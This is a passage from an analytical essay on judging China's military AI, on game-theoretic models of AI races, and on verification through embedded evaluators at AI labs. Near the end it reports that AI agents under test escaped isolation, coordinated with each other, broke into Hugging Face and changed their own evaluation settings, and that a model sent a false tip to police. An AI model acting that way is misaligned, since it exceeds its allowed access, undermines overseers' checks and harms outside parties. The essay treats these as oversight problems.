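Sixteen H100s fit into two servers and can run a good model, but they would need about 20 years to repeat the training of DeepSeek's V3. The laboratory that requested them wanted to use other people's models rather than build a rival. McFaul and Bresnick say that, to their knowledge, China's best models come from companies rather than the government. That is some evidence against a secret state laboratory with better models, although such a laboratory would be unlikely to request chips through public tenders.

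Two committees of the US House of Representatives reported similar requests in November 2026, according to *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026). They also said people linked to a military cyber intelligence unit had repeatedly visited the Beijing headquarters of the AI company Zhipu, most recently in August. The committees did not disclose what the visitors discussed.

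### What a tender cannot prove

A request shows that somebody in the PLA wanted a system, and an award shows that somebody agreed to supply it. Neither shows that the system works or that any unit uses it. When Reuters examined tenders and patents in October 2025, it could not establish whether all the products existed, according to the Taipei Times (2025).

The collections also include much that few people would call military AI. Probasco and colleagues counted data storage, virtual reality and factory automation as AI-related, and they usually included a request when it was unclear. Some of the space requests use a Chinese word that can mean either a target to attack or an object to detect, so an analyst who chooses the wrong meaning could mistake a telescope project for a weapons project.

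Other researchers cannot easily check these readings. The requests are no longer online, and Probasco and colleagues left out references to individual documents because the material is sensitive. They do invite readers to contact them with questions. McFaul and Bresnick go further than their evidence when they write that the PLA is "actively adopting" commercial language models. They acknowledge in the same article that procurement documents cannot show how widely the PLA has adopted AI. They are also arguing for tighter limits on chip exports, and their argument is more persuasive if the PLA is already using the models.

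Outside observers have the most difficulty seeing what happens after a trial. McFaul and colleagues note that a company that does well on a public contract may then receive private ones, by invitation or without competition. A successful prototype can therefore disappear from the public record, as a failed one does.

### Doubts in Chinese journals

CIA analysts could map Soviet space medicine because its doctors published papers. Chinese specialists in military AI publish too, and some are frank about its problems. Bresnick read 130 Chinese journal articles from 2020 to 2022 and found 59 that discussed obstacles to military AI. People at the PLA or its academies wrote 20 of the 59, defence-industry engineers and researchers wrote 16, and academics at other universities wrote 12. The other 11 were by writers with different affiliations or none listed.

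Many of the Chinese experts' worries were about data. Writers at the Dalian Naval Academy complained that the military still recorded some data on paper and seldom digitised it. Others pointed out that China had little combat data for training AI because it had not fought a war for more than four decades, and that exercises were a poor substitute. They also doubted that networks could carry enough video from drones, or keep working when an enemy jammed them. Some said that China lacked good standards for testing intelligent weapons, and that nobody could test such a weapon in every situation it might meet. Several warned that soldiers would not trust a system that could not explain its advice. Most of the experts thought the United States was ahead.

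These articles are good evidence of what specialists worried about, but weaker evidence of how the PLA was doing. Many authors had no access to secret work, and those who did could not write about it. Criticising the PLA can damage a career, so Bresnick also counted recommendations as signs of weakness. That is reasonable when people have to hint, but an engineer who merely proposed a better sensor could then count as a doubter.

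Some authors stood to gain from gloomy assessments. The vice-chairman of a sensor industry association wrote that Chinese sensors were much worse than the best foreign ones, and called on the state to fund the companies that make sensor materials. He may still have been right, as the American navy and army were about Soviet missiles.

Other complaints, about unexplained decisions and hacked networks, closely resemble those in American military writing, and one article cited a 2011 cyberattack on an American drone base as its example. Bresnick's search also favoured articles about danger, because he looked for AI together with weapons, nuclear weapons, deterrence or strategic stability.

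All these articles predate the language models that the PLA now requests. The procurement studies suggest that the PLA took many of the same problems seriously. In 2023 and 2024 its units asked for software to combine data from different sensors, clean up weak sonar signals and resist jamming. They also wanted AI to help commanders make decisions. Probasco and colleagues believe this is partly because the PLA doubts its own officers' judgement. The requests show that the PLA was still working on these problems, but not whether it solved them.

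The PLA's lack of combat experience remains a concern. *Peace Disease* (Jones, Heginbotham and Byman, 2026), named after a Chinese term for the complacency that comes with long peace, examines whether the PLA is ready for battle. It draws on interviews with officials and military personnel from the United States, Japan, Taiwan and elsewhere, including people who had encountered Chinese forces at sea, in the air and on land. Most interviewees did not want to be named, so readers cannot check their accounts.

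### The official American view

The US Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* states that China continues to speed up its development of military AI and expects to be able to fight and win a war over Taiwan by the end of 2027. That date is a Chinese goal, and official goals can be poor forecasts. In 1967 the Soviet government ordered a Moon landing by the end of 1968, but no cosmonaut ever landed there.

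Outsiders can check some of the department's judgements about AI. DefenseScoop's *New Pentagon report on China's military notes Beijing's progress on LLMs* (2025) quotes its finding that Chinese language models narrowed the gap with American ones in 2024. Anyone can test this on the published models. The department also says that civilian companies and universities support military research, and the award notices confirm that many of them do. Its previous report cited Chinese self-criticism, including complaints by military researchers that the PLA lacked people with the language skills to write convincing propaganda for foreigners.

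Other judgements have to be taken on trust. The department thinks smugglers have "likely" helped DeepSeek and Huawei get American chips for projects that could have military uses, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). In their 2025 threat assessment, the US intelligence agencies said the PLA probably planned to use language models to create fake news, imitate people and support attacks on networks, according to Dawn's *China poses top military, cyber threat to US*. The requests for deepfakes and cyber tools fit this, but the public cannot see what else the agencies relied on. The security company Recorded Future (2025) likewise concluded that the PLA had "likely" bought generative AI for intelligence work.

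Official and independent analysts read each other's work, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. Probasco and colleagues take part of their account of Chinese military doctrine from earlier Pentagon reports. The official reports also go out of date quickly. The one published in December 2025 mostly describes 2024, before DeepSeek released R1.

### Stronger or weaker than it looks?

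The PLA's AI may be stronger than it looks, mainly because the PLA does not have to build its own models. It can download Chinese models that are only months behind the best American ones and run them on closed networks, where no outsider would see them. Probasco and colleagues warn that American companies' lead in models does not guarantee that the American military will make better use of AI. The public requests also include no major weapons systems, so the PLA's most important work is probably missing from them.

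PLA researchers may also be borrowing from American models. Baptista (2026) reports in *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* that Chinese researchers used OpenAI and Anthropic models to train AI systems for defence. This gives the PLA a way to catch up, but it also suggests that the American models offered something the researchers could not easily get at home.

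The case for weakness rests on the PLA, the organisation that has to use the technology. *Department of War Just Released 2025 China Military Power Report* (2025), a summary of the Pentagon's report on the website of the China specialist Andrew Erickson, describes widespread removals of generals and admirals, some of them not previously public, and a naval vessel that sank at its pier. Corruption can put bad equipment into service and discourage honest reports about it. The removals might eventually make the PLA stronger, but for now it loses experienced commanders. It also lacks recent combat experience, which better language models do not provide.

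Both cases may be right about different kinds of work. A commercial model can already translate documents, write code and look for weaknesses in computer networks, and staff can check much of its output as they go. Observers who judge the PLA by its small contracts and old complaints may underestimate it at these tasks. They are more likely to overestimate its drone swarms and automatic targeting if they judge them by a parade or a tender, because these weapons have to work against an enemy who is jamming and deceiving them. The Chinese authors' doubts about data and testing matter most under those conditions.

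## Does knowing more about a rival make a race safer?

Procurement notices and satellite photographs help outsiders to judge a rival's AI, but better judgements could make a competition either safer or more dangerous. The supposed missile gap, which helped to justify a large American build-up, suggests that accurate ones would make it safer. Since 2013 several researchers have tested the question with mathematical models of races in which competitors can go faster by taking less care. More information makes a disaster less likely in some of these models and more likely in others, depending mostly on how close the competitors are, how much a small lead is worth and whether the competitors can react to what they learn.

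### A race in which ignorance is safest

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability x between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is x − s. The team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

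A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. If e is 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The model assumes that the teams reach a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

| What each team knows | Winner's safety level, n teams | Chance of disaster, two teams |
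|---|---|---|
| Nothing, not even its own capability | µ / en | 1 − µ/2e |
| Only its own capability | x / (en − e + 1) | 1 − 2µ/3(1 + e) |
| Every team's capability | Δ / e | e/µ − e²/3µ² |

Here x is the winner's capability and Δ is its lead in capability over the next team. A safety level above 1 counts as 1. The formulas in the last column are simplified and hold when µ is between e and 2e.

When two teams are bitter enemies, with e = 1 and µ = 2, a team that knows nothing expects to win half the time. If it drops one percentage point below full safety, its chance of winning rises by half a point, but its AI also becomes one point more likely to cause a disaster in the half of cases where it wins. The gain and the loss cancel out, so neither team cuts its precautions and there is no risk of disaster.

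Now suppose the teams' capabilities are 1.2 and 1.0. If each team knows only its own, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, and the chance of disaster is 40 per cent. If both teams know both numbers, the follower sees that it can win by setting its safety just over 0.2 below the leader's. The leader has to cut its safety to 0.2, the level at which the follower would have to give up all precautions to catch up. The chance of disaster is now 80 per cent.

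Knowing a rival's capability makes a race safer when the gap is wide. If the capabilities are 1.8 and 0.6, the leader accepts a 10 per cent risk if it knows only its own capability, but takes every precaution if it also knows its rival's. In three-quarters of cases, however, the gap is small enough that a leader who can see it cuts corners. Averaged over all cases, the chance of disaster is zero if the teams know nothing, 33 per cent if they know only their own capabilities and 42 per cent if they know both.

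Armstrong and colleagues write in their summary that danger increases the more the teams know, but their formulas don't always support this. With e = 0.5 and µ = 1, the chance of disaster is 56 per cent if teams know only their own capabilities but 42 per cent if they know everyone's. They acknowledge such exceptions in their discussion. Their firmest result is that a race is safest when no team knows any team's capabilities, including its own. In 2013 they thought AI researchers were close to that state because nobody knew how hard the problem was. Companies that constantly test their own models know more than that, so the useful comparison is between teams that know only their own capabilities and teams that know everyone's.

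### How much is a small lead worth?

In that model the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. Two countries again trade safety for speed, but the chance that country 1 wins is

1 / (1 + exp(−m(k₁ − k₂)))

where k₁ and k₂ are the countries' scores and m is the decisiveness of the race. With a lead of 0.1, a country wins 52 per cent of the time if m is 1, 65 per cent if m is 6, and almost always if m is 60. Armstrong and colleagues' model is the extreme case, in which m is infinite.

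Low decisiveness means that luck matters a lot, so a country gains little by cutting corners and the race is usually safer. Decisiveness also changes the effect of information. In one example, with enmity of 0.9, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge when decisiveness (m) is below 6 and more dangerous when it is above 6. As luck becomes more important, two countries that know they are level quickly stop cutting corners, because a small advantage no longer makes either sure of winning. Countries that don't know where their rival stands adjust more slowly.

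Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that openness helps in a new field, where nobody knows which efforts will succeed, and that secrecy is safer near the end of a race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two countries choosing between a race and a moratorium, and uses the same kind of curve. In that model, too, a lead is worth less when people are unsure whether superintelligence is possible.

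Armstrong and colleagues also assume that only the winner can cause a disaster, which matters for AI. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's carelessness cause one too, both countries take fewer precautions, because a country's own caution protects it less if its rival can still cause a disaster.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their theory with Cold War examples, not all of which fit it well. They argue that the Soviet Union might have prevented a dangerous missile race by credibly revealing how few ICBMs it had. But by their own figures, most of the American build-up came after 1961, when the United States already knew the Soviet force was small. The example is also about the number of weapons, whereas the danger in the model is an accident caused by haste.

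The space race is a better example of two close rivals taking risks because they could see each other. Emery-Xu and colleagues point to Sputnik, which led President Eisenhower to prioritise an American satellite project whose first attempt failed. Voskhod 1 is a stronger example, because the Americans' plans for the two-man Gemini were public and Korolev's engineers got ahead of it by sending up three men without spacesuits or an escape system. The theory also predicts that a leader who knows it is far ahead will be more careful. Day claims this about Apollo, though on weak evidence.

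### Rivals who can react

The competitors in both models choose their safety levels once and cannot respond to each other. Newer models let them respond, which gives information another use, because a company that would slow down if its rival did needs to know whether the rival has slowed down.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, study two firms whose progress raises the risk of a disaster that would ruin both. At some point each firm would prefer to stop for good if the other stopped too, but the firm that stops first falls behind until its rival notices. If news that a firm has stopped travels too slowly, both may race on until disaster strikes, which could not happen if the news were instant. But when the firms trust each other only moderately, somewhat faster news can backfire because it tempts each firm to wait until it sees the other stop. Stopping becomes worthwhile again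 only when the news travels even faster.

In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), firms can slow down and speed up again, but each new model stays hidden for a time L before its release. Safety research advances at a speed g, measured against a firm's top speed of 1. Two cautious firms keep to g. A firm that secretly races will have gained a lead of

L × (1 − g)

before its rival can see what it is doing. If safety research moves at half of top speed and models stay hidden for six months, the cheat gains the equivalent of three months' work at full speed.

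If the risk of disaster is low, the firms race no matter how much they can see of each other's progress. If the risk is high enough, they can keep to the slower pace however long models stay hidden. At intermediate levels of risk, they can keep to it only if models stay hidden for a short time. Fudenberg and Koh therefore suggest that firms could benefit from revealing their progress before release, for example through an evaluator working inside the company.

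Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, goes further and asks what would happen if companies shared their discoveries as well as news of their progress. If every company published its findings immediately, none could get ahead and none would have a reason to hurry. In Gan's main example, three racing companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, compared with 69 months under a common rule. The example assumes a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe at full speed, so these numbers are only illustrative. Gan also acknowledges that real companies publish late, keep some research private and have foreign rivals who read what they publish.

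The newer models are more realistic in this respect, because governments and AI companies can change course when they learn something new. But *Cooperating against Catastrophe* assumes that a rival can tell from a released AI model exactly how far its maker had got. Real estimates are much rougher. Estimates of the Chinese lag, for example, range from about three to eight months.

### Checking an international agreement

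Two governments that agreed to slow down would need a way to check each other. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the task into checking that each side has described its declared computing accurately and checking that neither side has any undeclared computing. It proposes six largely independent methods, called layers, so that a government could still catch a violation if one failed.

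| Layer | What it could confirm | How soon |
|---|---|---|
| Security features built into AI chips | what the chips have run | unsolved problems; insecure chips may need replacing |
| Devices that intercept data passing between chips | that the traffic matches the declared work | needs research, but could fit existing chips |
| Power meters and other sensors, with reruns of declared work | that the declared work is genuine and accounts for all the computing | needs research and secure computers that both sides trust |
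| Whistleblower programmes | any violation, including hidden data centres | ready with little preparation |
| Interviews with staff | any violation | ready with little preparation |
| National intelligence | any violation | precedents exist; a state can act alone |

The chip-based methods could eventually be the most precise, but Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could evade the first three layers until researchers make much more progress. In November 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought that engineers could take less than two years to design and test one kind of secure processor that would sit beside existing AI chips. They also pointed out that inspectors could start visiting data centres and counting chips immediately, if governments let them in.

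Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for enforcing an AI agreement. Seven included on-site inspectors, but only five included protection for whistleblowers. Most of the measures concerned chips that the inspectors already knew about. But as sites get smaller, finding hidden chips is the first task to become impossible, because satellites may miss the smallest sites. People who work at a hidden site, or sell chips to it, may be the best remaining source of information.

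How well whistleblowing works depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. If 500 people know and each independently has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one will is 99 per cent. If 50 people know, it falls to 39 per cent. These figures are too optimistic for a state that can frighten everyone at once. More than 500 organisations worked on the N1, but Soviet newspapers did not acknowledge the Moon programme until 1989. Baker and colleagues therefore discuss how to protect whistleblowers from their own governments. They suggest that staff should report privately and only on a narrow range of subjects, so that their reports don't expose unrelated secrets.

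### Evaluators inside the companies

Some American companies have begun to let outsiders in without a treaty. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed that every leading AI company give a team of outside evaluators lasting access like an employee's, and compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. Later that month six American companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, promising to work with independent auditors. The accord has no penalties and sets no limit on speed, so in Gan's model it does not slow the race.

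Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had started work on these terms. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators have company equipment and a workspace. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic cannot veto what they publish but can require them to remove certain sensitive information. Anthropic gives its other evaluators less access and more limited rights to publish.

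OpenAI described a similar arrangement in November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It has agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each of which works within an agreed scope. They publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication. A delay could matter as much as a deletion, because in Fudenberg and Koh's model cheating becomes more rewarding with every month that a company's progress stays hidden.

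An early report shows how much a company may want to remove. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic had the right to cut any non-public information from it, and cut most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could share its main conclusions about risk and tell readers that Anthropic had made cuts and whether the findings depended on them. It also listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

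The cuts in November were much heavier than those in a pilot study earlier in the year, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, except where it notes otherwise, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions. The pilot examined the risk of AI agents misbehaving inside the companies, while the November assessment examined how quickly a company was improving its research, which a competitor would particularly like to know.

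Readers of the November assessment have to take much of it on trust, but they know that something is missing. Soviet censors removed facts from TASS announcements without leaving a trace, so their readers did not know that anything was missing.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argued a month before the October announcement that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic to check it. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges adds that Anthropic can take back any authority METR has over it. Amodei's comparison with banking is weak on this point, since a bank cannot dismiss its government supervisors.

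An evaluator without authority could still make a race safer by telling rivals how far a company has got. Anthropic, for example, could in principle let METR publish a measure of its progress without revealing its methods. But the evidence for that measure may reveal them. If the evidence is withheld, rivals must decide whether to trust METR, and a Chinese company or government has less reason to do so than an American one.

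### How two American failures came out

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cyberattack skills broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Much of what the public knows comes from a short investigation that METR published in August. METR found that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from one another, had communicated on a message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

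OpenAI itself reported that on 19 July five agents had also run commands on its research computers and changed the settings of the evaluation. Hugging Face could have reported the attack on its own systems, but no outsider could have known what happened inside OpenAI's. California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that its safeguards were inadequate, and the case may reveal more.

In the same month as the break-in, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The police received the tip, but it was marked as spam, so they had no reason to connect it with an AI company. Anthropic took two months to detect and report the incident, a delay the police called "unacceptable". Anthropic made the incident public on 9 October, in a report on several unintended actions its models had taken on real websites.

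For at least some of the two months, Anthropic did not know what its model had done, so the delay was not necessarily concealment. Disclosure rules and embedded evaluators cannot reveal an unnoticed incident unless the evaluators find it themselves. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, said of METR's new role that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access, according to EconoTimes.

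Both companies published facts that embarrassed them, which the Soviet space programme rarely did. But they largely chose when to publish, and outsiders cannot tell how many other incidents went unnoticed or unreported. The known cases are also a poor basis for comparing American companies with Chinese ones, because a company that looks for failures and reports them will appear to have more. Newspaper readers in 1961 had the same trouble comparing American and Soviet space probes, because the American failures were public and most of the Soviet ones were not.
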